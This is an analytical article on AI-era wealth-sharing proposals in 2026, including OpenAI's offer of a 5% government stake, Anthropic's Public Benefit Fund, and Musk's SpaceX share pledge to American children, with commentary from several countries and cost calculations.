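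In early July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of the company and wanted other AI companies to do the same. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) puts the stake's value at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. That is about $125 for each American. If a fund held the stake and paid out 5% a year, as Alaska's rules allow, each person would receive a little over $6 a year. Even if several companies of the same size joined, the yearly payment would be far below a basic income unless their value rose enormously.

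### The arguments over ownership and cash

The main argument for ownership is that a stake grows with the industry. If AI companies become ten times as profitable, dividends can rise tenfold, while a payment of $1,000 a month stays the same until lawmakers increase it. Gardels adds that the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of shares, so without a change in ownership most of the gains would go to people who are already wealthy. This is a good argument against a fixed payment but a weaker one against cash payments in general, because a law could link a basic income to company profits or the size of the economy.

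AI shares could also work as a kind of insurance against job loss. If AI replaces many workers, its makers may earn very large profits. If it disappoints, their shares may fall, but people are more likely to keep their jobs. But the insurance fails if workers lose their jobs and the profits go elsewhere. For instance, competition might force AI developers to cut their prices, so that their customers or chip manufacturers gained instead. A fund that owned shares across the whole economy would protect better against this than one that held a few AI companies.

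The usual objection to cash payments is their cost. Rajan cites an estimate that paying every American $10,000 a year would cost more than $3 trillion, nearly all federal tax revenue. The comparison is out of date because federal revenue now exceeds $5 trillion, but the payments would still require an enormous tax increase or deep cuts to other spending. A fund of donated shares avoids a yearly bill for taxpayers, but each dollar it pays out is a dollar that other shareholders do not receive. A large compulsory transfer of shares is a tax, and Sanders openly calls it one.

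Critics object that the ownership plans tie people's welfare to technology companies whose fortunes can change quickly. Futurism made this point about OpenAI's fund and preferred expanding UBI and unemployment insurance. In June 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cited internal projections that OpenAI would lose $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. A loss-making company's shares can still gain value, but a fund would have to sell some of them to give people money in the meantime.

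Government ownership raises a further problem because the state also regulates these companies. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that officials would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that he believed was already under way. Giving the shares directly to citizens would keep the government from voting them, but millions of voters would then have a financial reason to oppose rules that might lower the share price.

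Other critics would rather tax the companies, which would let the government direct the money to people who have lost their jobs. Weeks argues that private schemes could make people dependent on corporations, and that real redistribution needs legislation and progressive taxes, which take a larger share from people with higher incomes. One advantage of shares over a tax on profits is that they can be valuable before a company makes a profit. But the blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that 5% would not cover the damage if AI did what its makers predict. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt, and one who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to win favour with the administration.

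### From public funds to private gifts

A company's voluntary gift of 5% was thus a familiar idea before October 2026, but OpenAI had offered its shares to the government, a deal that would probably have needed an act of Congress. In July, Axios mentioned the possibility of putting AI companies' shares into Trump Accounts instead, so that households would own them. The Treasury's September rules on gifts of a single company's stock then made this practical for children.

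Unlike the earlier plans, Anthropic's fund and Musk's pledge left the decisions to the donors. In June, Anthropic had described accounts that the law would create and policymakers would open to AI shares, and a person close to the company told the *Financial Times* that it was not in talks about giving the government a stake. In October, it placed the promised 5% in an entity of its own. Musk relied on accounts that Congress had created, but he chose the recipients and the number of shares himself. In his April post, he had proposed that the federal government pay for a universal high income, without committing himself or his companies to contribute.

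## Anthropic's fund and Musk's pledge in October 2026

Michael and Susan Dell promised money to American children before Musk did, pledging $6.25 billion in December 2025. Their gift covers roughly a third of Americans under 18. The money goes into index funds, so what a child has at 18 will not depend on how Dell's computer company performs.

Gwynne Shotwell's gift tied children's savings to the donor's company. On 6 July 2026 she said she would give one SpaceX share each to more than two million children, with a focus on lower-income families in Texas, where SpaceX is based. Hoffman (2026) reported in *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts* that this was about a fifth of the Class A shares she owned or had an option to buy. Class A shares carry one vote each. Shotwell, Musk and other executives also own Class B shares, which carry more votes each.

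At first it was unclear how the transfer would work. The Treasury had just announced that the accounts could accept donated stock, but the law that created them requires their investments to track an index, which a single company's stock does not do. The Treasury then issued its rules on such gifts in September. According to Hoffman, the White House had also held talks with SpaceX about donating stock, which Semafor first reported in June, four months before Musk's pledge.

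### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its fund on Sunday, 18 October. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) proposes putting 5% of the company's shares into the fund at once if stockholders approve. Anthropic gave no dollar value. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), a machine-run review of the news coverage, put the stake at $48.25 billion, based on investors' last valuation of the company at $965 billion.

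News reports gave different impressions of whether the gift was final. Stockholders had not yet approved Anthropic's plan to give 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. KSL's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* mentioned the need for approval in its first sentence, but AP's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) left it out. Three days later the company was still seeking approval, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Stockholders had evidently approved the plan by 20 November, when the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026) that Anthropic had put 846.84 million shares into the fund.

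Zinner (2026) reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic went public that week at $83 a share and closed at $88.91 on 20 November. At that price, the fund's shares were worth about $75 billion.

Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The company did not name the baseline in October, but 日本時事新聞 later reported that it was the price at which Anthropic went public. The first extra 2% could therefore come when the share price reaches $124.50. The fund would then hold 7% of the company instead of 5%, and each share would be worth 50% more than the baseline, so the fund's value would roughly double.

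The Stochastic Parrot pointed out that the announcement could be read in two ways after the first threshold, $124.50. If each 50% rise is measured from the original baseline, the next thresholds are $166, $207.50 and $249. If each is measured from the previous threshold, the second is $186.75 and the third is about $280. At a share price of $250, the fund could hold up to 13% of the company on the first reading but only 9% on the second. The board can also decide not to add anything.

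Anthropic set up the fund as a wholly owned limited liability company (LLC) instead of a tax-exempt charity because an LLC can switch between different forms of giving. A charity might struggle to justify giving shares to millions of people regardless of need, because it has to serve charitable purposes. An LLC can do so, and it can also invest in businesses. The disadvantage for the public is weaker oversight. American private foundations, the type of charity many rich families use, generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year and publish a list of their grants, but an LLC doesn't have to do either. An LLC can also spend money on politics, though Anthropic promised not to use any of the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country.

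Because Anthropic owns the fund, whoever controls Anthropic can control the fund. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes an unusual division of power. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects most of the board. A separate company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Ordinary shareholders therefore have little say over what the fund does, and the people it is meant to help have no say. In October Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its support, as EconoTimes noted.

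Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. This probably makes it easier for them to defend giving away shares if investors object, but it does not determine how much they should give, or to whom. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) cited experts who said the company's arrangements left it wide leeway in how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thought the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

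The fund would pay for things with no commercial value to Anthropic, since the company already does its safety research and offers discounts to nonprofits as part of its business. The two examples in the announcement were large donations to traditional nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations". Anthropic linked the fund to jobs in particular. It had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers, and thought that "bolder approaches may be needed" because AI was advancing so quickly. At the October valuation, the fund was about 240 times as large as that commitment. However, Anthropic did not promise to spend any particular share of the fund on people who lose their jobs.

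The company also said that roughly 20% of its shares would go to the public good. Most of that is outside the fund, including the co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth and a programme in which Anthropic matches shares that employees donate. About half of the staff take part, according to AP. The founders and employees may give to different causes, so the 20% is not a single pool of money that could support displaced workers.

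### Musk's reply and the pledge

Musk replied to Anthropic's post, "I recommend giving the shares directly to the public." On Monday, 19 October, he promised to give one SpaceX share to "every kid in America" in the following year, and added, "This will be the first of many." ABC News reported that he gave no details of how he would do this.

The phrase "every kid in America" left several important questions open:

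- **Age.** Estimates of the cost assumed that "kid" meant anyone under 18. About four million Americans turn 18 each year, so millions of those who were children on the day of the pledge could be adults before the shares arrive. Musk did not explain whether they would still get one, or whether a baby born in 2027 would.
- **Citizenship and residence.** The words could include a foreign child who lives in Texas and exclude an American child who lives in London. A rule based on citizenship would do the opposite.
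- **Delivery.** Children cannot normally manage a brokerage account themselves. Trump Accounts were an obvious route, since the Treasury had finished enrolling children automatically on 1 October, but a child without a Social Security number cannot have one.

SpaceX shares closed at $146.03 on the Friday before the pledge. At that price, the pledge would cost roughly $10.5 billion for about 72 million children. ABC News used 73 million children and estimated the cost at $10.66 billion. Goswami (2026), in *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children*, put it at about $10.8 billion, or approximately 1% of Musk's holdings in SpaceX.

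Musk promised a number of shares rather than a sum of money, so these figures show only what the gift would have been worth that day. SpaceX shares had fallen 35.3% from their peak of about $226, reached days after the company went public in June. At that price, one share for every child would have been worth around $16 billion. A child who receives a share in 2027 will get whatever it is worth then. The Dells' gift is fixed at $250 until it is paid, although the index fund can fall afterwards.

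The pledge came as public distrust of AI was growing. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In *Musk pledges SpaceX share giveaway to every US child*, Rao (2026) described the offer as the latest effort by AI leaders to win over a sceptical public. Musk also made the pledge two weeks before the midterm elections. ABC News noted that he was the largest known donor, having given more than $276 million since July to help Republicans keep control of Congress. None of this proves why he made the pledge, and families would benefit from the shares whatever his motive.

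### "Universal high income"

A social media user reportedly called the gift the start of UBI, and Musk answered that it was universal high income. His reply linked the pledge to the future he had been predicting since 2023. But in April he had described universal high income as cheques from the federal government. The October pledge was for shares from a private donor, and it left out adults.

One share is also far from a high income. At a 4% dividend yield and the October price, even $1,000 a month would take more than 2,000 shares. Musk's answer makes more sense if he meant the gift as a first step, with many more shares to follow as AI made companies richer. Even then, he had not said how many shares people would get, or how they would live while waiting for the shares to grow in value.

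### The response from Anthropic and the discussions at OpenAI

Anthropic did not publicly take up Musk's advice. On the day of his pledge, Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin (2026), in *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans*, reported that the company had not said whether the fund's shares would go directly to Americans. Yet its announcement had mentioned direct distributions before Musk replied. The two sides therefore differed less over whether people could receive something directly than over who should receive it and who should choose the recipients. The phrase "specific populations" suggests groups with a particular need, such as workers in an occupation that AI has taken over, rather than the whole public. It leaves open whether they would receive shares or cash.

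On 20 October Rao mentioned Musk's offer alongside Anthropic's fund and reports of discussions at OpenAI, whose best-known proposal was the 5% stake for the federal government. OpenAI had thus offered shares to the state, Anthropic to an entity it owned, and Musk to individual children.

### How the two designs compare

The earlier gifts help to show the size of the October announcements. The values below are from the time of each announcement.

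| Gift | Total value | Intended recipients | Value per recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and Susan Dell, December 2025 | $6.25 billion | 25 million children | $250 |
| Gwynne Shotwell, July 2026 | $320 million | More than 2 million children | One share, then worth $165 |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, 18 October 2026 | About $48 billion | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |
| Musk, 19 October 2026 | About $10.5 billion | About 72 million children | One share, then worth $146 |

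Musk's pledge was worth more in total than the Dells' gift but less per child, because he spread it over almost three times as many children. Anthropic's stake was between four and five times as valuable as Musk's pledge. If Anthropic had followed his advice and divided the 5% equally among 72 million children, each would have received about $670 of shares at the October valuation. Divided among all 340 million Americans, the shares would have been worth about $140 each.

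The best argument for Musk's design is that it leaves little room for favouritism. Every child gets the same, and the donor cannot pass over a family because of its politics or because its troubles attract less sympathy. The children own the shares once they receive them, whereas a wholly owned fund gives people no such claim. Even after the November transfer, Anthropic still controlled the company that held the shares, and the public would gain only when the fund gave them away or spent the proceeds from selling them.

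Anthropic's design can do much more than Musk's for people whom AI harms. A 50-year-old translator with no children who lost her job would get nothing from Musk's pledge, and a colleague with two children would get two shares that the family could not use to pay the rent. The fund could support both of them, and could wait to see which occupations AI affects before choosing whom to help. If it spent 5% of its value each year, it would spend nearly $3.8 billion at the November share price, enough to give $20,000 each to about 188,000 people. The same money would provide only $11 for each American. This advantage depends on Anthropic choosing to help displaced workers and choosing well. It is also awkward for a company to decide who deserves compensation for the effects of its own products.

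In October, Anthropic's plan still needed stockholder approval, and Musk had only made a promise on social media. Anthropic completed its first step within about a month. Future additions to the fund are up to the board, and any future gifts from Musk are up to him.

Anthropic's fund could also reach people in more countries than Musk's pledge. Anthropic set no national limit, so the fund could pay for retraining in India or give cash to workers in Kenya. It would have to be selective, because even $75 billion is only about $9 for each person in the world. Musk offered shares only to children in America, although people in many other countries pay for SpaceX's satellite internet service and may lose work to AI.

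## How commentators in France, India and elsewhere read the pledge

Newspapers in many countries reported Musk's pledge, but much of the coverage came from news agencies. In India, *Elon Musk pledges a share of his SpaceX company* (The New Indian Express, 2026) was an Associated Press report, and *Elon Musk Says He’ll Gift SpaceX Shares to ‘Every Kid in America’* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) came from Bloomberg. *Anthropic, Musk outline dueling approaches to AI-era philanthropy* (Hindustan Times, 2026) also appears to be agency copy. In France, *Musk promet une action SpaceX à chaque enfant américain* (Euronews, 2026) was the French version of a story the broadcaster ran in several languages. Articles like these reported the pledge but are poor evidence of what Indian or French writers thought of it.

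Fewer writers gave their own opinions, mostly on 20 and 21 October, when Musk had explained very little about how the gift would work. Some saw it as a first step towards universal income. Others objected that it gave nobody a right to anything, or that Musk would gain more from it than the children would.

### An early form of universal income

*Elon Musk Giving Out SpaceX Shares As ‘Universal Basic Income’* (2026), which the Montana business site MATR republished on 26 October, made the most direct link with universal income. But its text called the gift a step toward "universal basic capital", which is more accurate than the headline because the children would receive an asset rather than a regular payment. The article also noted that politicians in both parties were taking an interest in the idea. This is fair, since Sanders and Trump had each wanted the public to own part of the AI companies,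 although they expected the government to hold the shares.

In France, the October headlines described the pledge as a promise or a gift. An article by Jacquet included *revenu universel* among its keywords, but it appeared on 28 November, after Musk had doubled the pledge. In India, the technology desk of the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) connected the shares with AI's possible social impact.

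The Chinese technology publication ifanr examined universal income in more detail and was sceptical in *马斯克画饼全民高收入，AI干了我的活，还能给我分钱？* (2026), published on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网). The title means roughly "Musk draws a pie of universal high income: AI did my job, will it share the money with me?" In Chinese, drawing someone a pie means promising them something that may never arrive.

The article distinguished Musk's universal high income from a basic income. A government could start paying a modest basic income as soon as it had the money, but could not provide Musk's version until AI and robots were productive enough for most people to stop working.

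ifanr cited an objection from Steve Hanke, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, who doubts that AI will provide services free or almost free because it needs so much electricity, water, chips and investment in data centres. This is a good reply to anyone who expects everything to cost nothing. It is weaker against the claim that many things will become much cheaper, which could still make people better off if they had some income to spend.

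The article also suggested that gifts like Musk's and Anthropic's could keep the economy going, when machines produce more than people can afford, by giving people money to spend. Musk's gift could do very little of this, because $10.5 billion is roughly 0.05% of the $20 trillion or so that Americans spend on consumption each year, and most children could not sell their shares for years. Anthropic's fund could support spending sooner, but only if it handed out cash.

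Some months before the pledge, the economist Ioana Marinescu, who co-wrote the main study of Alaska's dividend, raised a political doubt about universal income. In Fortune (2026), she worried that people who benefit from AI would later ask, "why do we have to pay for all these people's problems?" She added that nobody yet knew exactly who would win and who would lose. Once the winners know who they are, they have less reason to share, just as people are less willing to buy insurance once they know they won't need it.

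Transferring shares early is one answer to her worry. A child who already owns a SpaceX share will gain if the company does well, and Musk cannot change his mind once he sees how much the share is worth. But this protects only the shares he has delivered, and giving away a small fraction of his holding does not show that he would accept a tax large enough to pay everyone an income.

### A gift without a right

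On 20 October the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published *给全美儿童送SpaceX股票，马斯克要变身马克思？* (2026), a long essay by the blogger behind the WeChat account 不懂经 (Budongjing). Its title asks whether Musk is turning into Marx, a pun on their similar Chinese names, Masike and Makesi. The essay examines why some of the richest people in the world have begun competing to give ordinary people a share of their companies, rather than whether Musk is generous.

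The blog post opens with President Franklin Roosevelt signing the Social Security Act on 14 August 1935. American workers would pay part of their wages into the system and receive a monthly pension in old age. The blogger treats this as part of a wider bargain after the Great Depression, in which people exchanged their labour for wages, security and eventually a house. The share of American households that owned their home rose from 43.6% in 1940 to 61.9% in 1960.

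Roosevelt and Congress wrote the terms of that bargain, but in the blogger's view, technology companies and their owners are writing the first drafts of the next one. The blogger points out that in April Musk wanted the federal government to send cheques, whereas by October he was pledging shares himself. According to a summary that 虎嗅网 printed above the essay, voters could change Social Security, but Musk's gift carries only his signature and he can stop it at any time.

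The blogger also uses Marx to distinguish receiving part of what society produces from having a say in how it is produced. In the *Communist Manifesto*, Marx and Engels wrote that communism would let people own products and take away only the power to use ownership to control other people's labour. Musk's gift, by contrast, hands out a little property and leaves control of the company unchanged. According to the summary, Musk has 82% of SpaceX's votes, while the 72 million donated shares would carry only about 0.1%, even if every child's family voted the same way.

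This is a strong criticism of relying on Musk's promise, but the essay makes Social Security sound more like an ordinary contract than it is. The 1935 law left out farm workers and domestic servants, and monthly pensions did not begin until 1940. The government also did not save each worker's contributions for that worker. Ida May Fuller, the first person to receive a monthly pension, had paid $24.75 in Social Security tax and collected almost $23,000, most of it paid for by younger workers, before she died at 100.

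Congress can also reduce future benefits, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Flemming v. Nestor*. Social Security has lasted mainly because tens of millions of voters depend on it and would punish politicians who cut it, whereas Musk does not face an election. But neither he nor Congress could easily take back a share that a child already owns, so the blogger's objection applies much more to shares Musk has yet to deliver than to those he has delivered.

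The essay gives two earlier examples of leaders who used benefits or shares to win people over. In 1878 the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced a law against socialist organisations. Five years later he began a series of public insurance schemes, starting with sickness insurance. Historians usually think he wanted to win workers' support before the socialists could. Whatever his motive, German workers gained legal claims to benefits, and the system survived both Bismarck and the monarchy. If Congress turned Musk's idea into a yearly public deposit, Musk's motives would matter much less too.

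The other example is Margaret Thatcher's sale of state companies in Britain. The essay reports that direct share ownership rose from about 7% of adults in 1979 to around 24% later. Many new shareholders sold quickly for a profit, so broad ownership did not always last. The Treasury's rules for Trump Accounts can prevent quick sales by locking donated stock for up to five years, but they don't require young adults to keep it after that.

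### Public relations, tax savings and unsolved problems

Several journalists, including Rao in the United States, connected the October gifts with public hostility to AI. The National, in the United Arab Emirates, did so in the headline *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). In France, the technology site Developpez.com wrote in *Elon Musk promet une action de SpaceX* that technology companies' effects on society were under closer scrutiny.

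The fullest version of this argument came from India, in Pillai's *AI Philanthropy*, a comment for *Open* magazine. Pillai pointed out that most AI companies were struggling to make a profit and faced intense competition. Companies in that position do not usually give much away. He thought AI companies had to give because AI could cause mass unemployment and because data centres use up local resources, which had led to protests from Thane, near Mumbai, to Memphis. In his view, the companies knew that many people would come to hate them, and the gifts were "a form of reputation management".

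Pillai called this legitimate corporate social responsibility and told readers to take what the companies offered without being too thankful. His argument leaves open whether the gifts match the harm. Musk would give a child who lives beside a noisy data centre the same single share as a child who lives hundreds of miles from the nearest one.

Two days after Musk's pledge, Trump suggested something closer to compensation. He wrote that companies building data centres should pay a "dividend" to the host community or to individuals in it, though he named no amount. Such a payment would compensate people for living near a data centre, but it would not reach anyone who lost a job to AI in a town without one.

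The American radio programme Marketplace questioned how much Musk would give up. In its *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026), Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, estimated that donating roughly $10 billion through a charitable vehicle could save Musk about $7 billion in tax. She thought he and SpaceX would benefit more than any child with one share, and that $150 of stock would do "nothing" for anybody.

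American tax law makes giving away shares unusually attractive to founders. A founder who sells shares that cost almost nothing pays federal tax of up to 23.8% on nearly the whole price. If Musk gave away $10.5 billion of such shares, he would avoid up to $2.5 billion in tax. He could also deduct the gift from his taxable income, which could save another $3.7 billion at a top rate of about 35%. The two savings could total $6.2 billion, and Madoff's higher figure may also include estate tax.

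Musk might not be able to use all of these savings. The deduction for gifts of this kind is generally limited to 30% of the donor's income in a year, so he would need an income of $35 billion to use the whole deduction in one year, although he could carry the unused part forward for five years. He could also have avoided the tax on a sale by keeping the shares. Even with the full $7 billion in savings, he would be $3.5 billion poorer than if he had sold the shares and paid the tax.

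If Madoff's estimate is right, though, the public would bear two-thirds of the cost of the gift through lost tax revenue, or about $97 of the $146 each child would receive. Musk would decide who got the money, and Congress would have $7 billion less to spend on programmes of its own choosing. This weakens the idea that private gifts relieve the state of a burden.

Madoff's other point, that $150 does nothing for anybody, is too strong. That amount could pay for school shoes or a textbook, but the family could not spend it now. The pledge would matter more if Musk gave many more shares or if SpaceX became far more valuable.

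Marketplace also interviewed Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, about Anthropic's fund. He said that Anthropic had no obligation to give anything away and could take all the money back.

In *Beware of AI billionaires bearing gifts*, Crosby and Sims (2026) stressed how little Musk had specified, although he had answered "Yes" on X to a post about using Trump Accounts. The French site 24matins raised similar questions in *Elon Musk veut offrir une action SpaceX à chaque enfant américain* (2026). These complaints were reasonable the day after the pledge, but vague terms are easier for a donor to fix later than the lack of a legal obligation.

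In TechRadar's *Elon Musk's stock grants and Anthropic's public fund are band-aids*, Lance Ulanoff compared both plans to sticking plasters on an open wound. He complained that AI leaders were offering "cold, hard cash" instead of dealing with job losses, data centres, AI that might escape control and the flood of poor machine-made content known as AI slop. Neither company had offered cash, but his point does not depend on that, since a gift of shares cannot make an AI system safer or stop people publishing slop.

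Job losses differ from the other problems on Ulanoff's list because money can do a great deal for someone who has lost a wage. A company can also give people money and still tackle the cause. In June, Anthropic had proposed wage insurance and training grants, and had suggested new taxes to study. Ulanoff's criticism is more convincing against Musk, who had forecast the end of most work and proposed government cheques, but had offered no comparable plan for the years before then.

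### An education in capitalism

In France, the writer and journalist Hugues Serraf welcomed the pledge ironically. The headline of his Atlantico column, *Distribution d actions SpaceX aux écoliers* (2026), credits Musk with educating 72 million American children in capitalism. The introduction calls the gift "Christmas in October" and says that these schoolchildren, at least, will not be short of means.

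Serraf was joking, but others argue seriously that owning a share can change how people think, even if it is not worth much. 虎嗅网's essay quotes an email in which the investor Peter Thiel warned Mark Zuckerberg that people without a stake in capitalism may turn against it. It also quotes the Treasury's rules for donated stock, according to which donors hope the holding period will make children and families feel they share in the company's fortunes.

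American opinion gives supporters of capitalism some reason to want this. The essay cites a Gallup survey in which only 13% of Americans aged 18 to 34 saw no benefits in socialism, compared with 42% of those over 55. Asked what they liked about socialism, younger people tended to mention a safety net and equality, and few mentioned government control. The blogger concluded that young Americans wanted security more than power, and that companies could provide that security.

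One SpaceX share provides very little security, however. It does not protect a family from rent increases or pay a hospital bill. If the share price rose by 10%, a child would gain about $15, which is unlikely to win a family that cannot afford a home over to capitalism. The holding would have to be much larger to have the effect Thiel had in mind.

A child could still learn something useful from watching an investment over many years. SpaceX shares had already fallen by more than a third from their peak, so children might first learn that prices go down as well as up. But a single company's stock is an odd way to teach sensible investing, since most advisers tell beginners to spread their money across many companies, as the index funds in Trump Accounts already do. Children would also have to know that they own the shares, and Britain's experience with the Child Trust Fund suggests that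 many will not.

### Two days of American pay

The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE technology competitions and has interviewed Musk, thought Musk's pledge and Anthropic's fund were far too small but pointed in the right direction. In *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, Diamandis (2026) put their combined value at about two days of what Americans earn from work.

He valued Musk's gift, about 1.5% of Musk's 4.8 billion SpaceX shares, at $10.5 billion. For Anthropic, he used reports that the company would go public at a value of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At the lower figure, 5% of the company was worth $75 billion, so the two gifts came to $85.5 billion. Americans received $15.7 trillion in wages and benefits in 2025, or $43 billion a day, so the gifts equaled 1.99 days of wages and benefits.

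The sum is correct, and the valuation was a good guess, since the fund's shares were worth about $75 billion after Anthropic went public. Other valuations would have changed the answer only modestly.

| Value of Anthropic | Value of its 5% | Both gifts together | Days of American pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $965 billion (investors' last valuation before October) | $48 billion | $59 billion | 1.4 |
| $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | $85.5 billion | 2.0 |
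| $2 trillion | $100 billion | $110.5 billion | 2.6 |

The "two days of pay" are calendar days. Diamandis divided by 365, but most people work about 260 days a year, so the gifts were worth only about 1.4 working days. His $15.7 trillion pay total also includes employers' contributions to pensions and health insurance, and the gifts would have covered slightly more time if he had counted only wages.

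The comparison also sets a one-time gift against annual wages. The $85.5 billion would replace Americans' wages for two days. If they kept it and it yielded 4% a year, it would bring in $3.4 billion annually, or just under two hours of the country's pay. Providing a full day's pay every year at that yield would require gifts worth about $1.1 trillion.

Diamandis recognised this problem. He calculated that giving each of America's 269.8 million adults $10,000 a year would cost $2.7 trillion annually, and described even the biggest fortunes as "one-time paychecks". Musk's entire SpaceX holding was worth about $700 billion at the October price. Even if Musk could sell all of it without lowering the price, it would pay for only about three months of such an income.

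Diamandis nevertheless preferred ownership to cash, because "a paycheck gets spent" while "shares compound". But shares compound only while their owner reinvests the money to earn returns on earlier returns, and a person who has lost a job usually has to spend it. Someone with a comfortable income can invest a cash payment, which then compounds as a donated share would.

Diamandis also expected cash payments. During the pandemic, the US government sent each eligible adult $3,200 in three rounds of cheques. He predicted that unrest over AI would eventually lead it to pay everyone $3,000 a month. In an interview in January, Musk had told him to expect both universal high income and social unrest. Diamandis called these payments the "renter's path", because people would receive printed money and own nothing that grows.

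Paying every adult $3,000 a month would cost about $9.7 trillion a year, nearly twice what the federal government collects in tax. Printing that much money could easily cause inflation, which is a reason to avoid very large payments without taxes to fund them. A government could instead pay a smaller income from taxes, or invest public money in shares and pay people the returns, so citizens do not have to choose between a cheque and a stake in the economy.

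Diamandis cited the Homestead Act of 1862 as a precedent for spreading ownership. Under the act, the government gave 160-acre plots to settlers who would work them. About 1.6 million claims succeeded, covering around 10% of US land. Diamandis thought computing power was now as important as land had been then.

The comparison shows that a government can distribute valuable assets to a large number of people. But a farm could house and feed a family, which one share cannot do. Settlers also supplied their own labour, which many people fear will lose its value. The government had taken much of the land from Native Americans, so it was not free to everyone. The Act set out who could claim land and what they had to do, so it is a better precedent for a public programme than for a billionaire's gift.

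Diamandis's most useful point may be administrative. The scientist and entrepreneur Alex Wissner-Gross had told him that America lacked experience with "universal basic equity", meaning shares for everyone. The government knew how to collect taxes and send cheques, but had never put shares into tens of millions of individual accounts. If Musk's gift made that routine, Congress could later use the same accounts for larger public deposits, though it would still have to fund them.

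### The writers' countries and the children left out

Commentators in different countries made some of the same arguments. Pillai in India and Rao in the United States both linked the gifts with the companies' reputations, as did headlines in France and the United Arab Emirates. A Chinese blogger and an American law professor both worried that the givers had no duty to continue. These few articles by individual writers do not show a French, Indian or Chinese view of Musk's pledge.

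Writers used local comparisons to explain the pledge. The Chinese blogger likened the old American bargain to the *danwei*, the work unit that once gave Chinese employees housing and welfare as well as a job. For a younger generation in China, the bargain was to study hard, find a good job and buy a flat. Pillai mentioned protests near Mumbai. Atlantico tagged Serraf's column with the name of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire.

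Foreign readers also had a reason to see the gift differently, since their own children would get nothing. AI could take jobs in any of these countries, and Pillai described its costs as worldwide. ifanr asked in its title whether an AI that has done someone's job will also share the money, and under Musk's plan a Chinese worker would get none.

Another reason to look beyond America, suggested by the Chinese blogger's essay, is that AI companies train their models on text by people all over the world. The blogger told readers that their answers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, were probably in the training data. The essay also cites a book about AGI, according to which Amodei wrote an internal paper in 2021 on compensating people who produce data. He reportedly argued that large companies were training models on the work of many scattered people and keeping the profits.

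If people deserve a share because their writing helped to build AI, there is no obvious reason to limit the gift to Americans, or to children, who have produced very little of that writing. But a worldwide gift would be harder to deliver, because Trump Accounts exist only in the United States, and Musk's $10.5 billion would come to less than $5 for each of the world's roughly 2.4 billion children.

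## The pledge doubled and made yearly in November 2026

In October Musk had promised a number of shares and a rough date, but had not explained how children would get them. On 25 November, the day before Thanksgiving, SpaceX joined the pledge with a release titled *SpaceX to Invest in the Next Generation of Americans*. The company promised one newly issued Class A share to "every currently active Trump Account" and announced that Musk would personally match the number of shares it gave.

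In a post on X, Musk described the plan more broadly than the company did, promising every child in America two shares, "one from the company and one from me personally" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*). CBS News' *Elon Musk and SpaceX pledge two shares per U.S. child* (2026) also described a gift to every child in the country, while *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts* (Sinkewicz, 2026) used the company's narrower wording. The difference matters because some children have no account, and many accounts may not count as active.

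In October, Musk had promised each child one SpaceX share. In November the promise rose to two, one from Musk and one from SpaceX. SpaceX's share price had fallen by about 13% since the first pledge, so the value of the stock a child could expect rose by about 75%, from $146 to about $255, rather than doubling. Berkowitz linked the fall in the share price to a wider sell-off in AI-related shares.

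SpaceX gave no dates. Musk supplied them on X, and Lin reported them together with the timing of Gwynne Shotwell's separate gift.

| Gift | Where the shares come from | Date announced |
|---|---|---|
| Shotwell's share for more than 2 million children | Her and her husband's holdings | First distribution in December 2026 |
| SpaceX's share for each active account | New shares | December 2026 |
| Musk's matching share | His own holdings | June 2027 |
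| Musk's further share every year | Not explained | No start date |

Musk has to wait because of a lockup, a period after a company goes public when insiders may not sell or transfer their shares. SpaceX went public in June 2026, and his lockup ends a year later. The company does not have to wait because it is creating new shares for its half. A teenager in a lower-income area could receive one share from each of the three donors, worth about $382 in total at the November price.

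### Who pays for the shares

At the closing price of $127.44, two shares for each of nearly 70 million accounts are worth about $17.8 billion. Berkowitz calculated $18.35 billion by counting all 72 million American minors instead of the accounts. By either estimate, Musk's pledge is the largest to Trump Accounts so far, nearly three times the Dells' and almost twice the total deposited in the accounts by late November.

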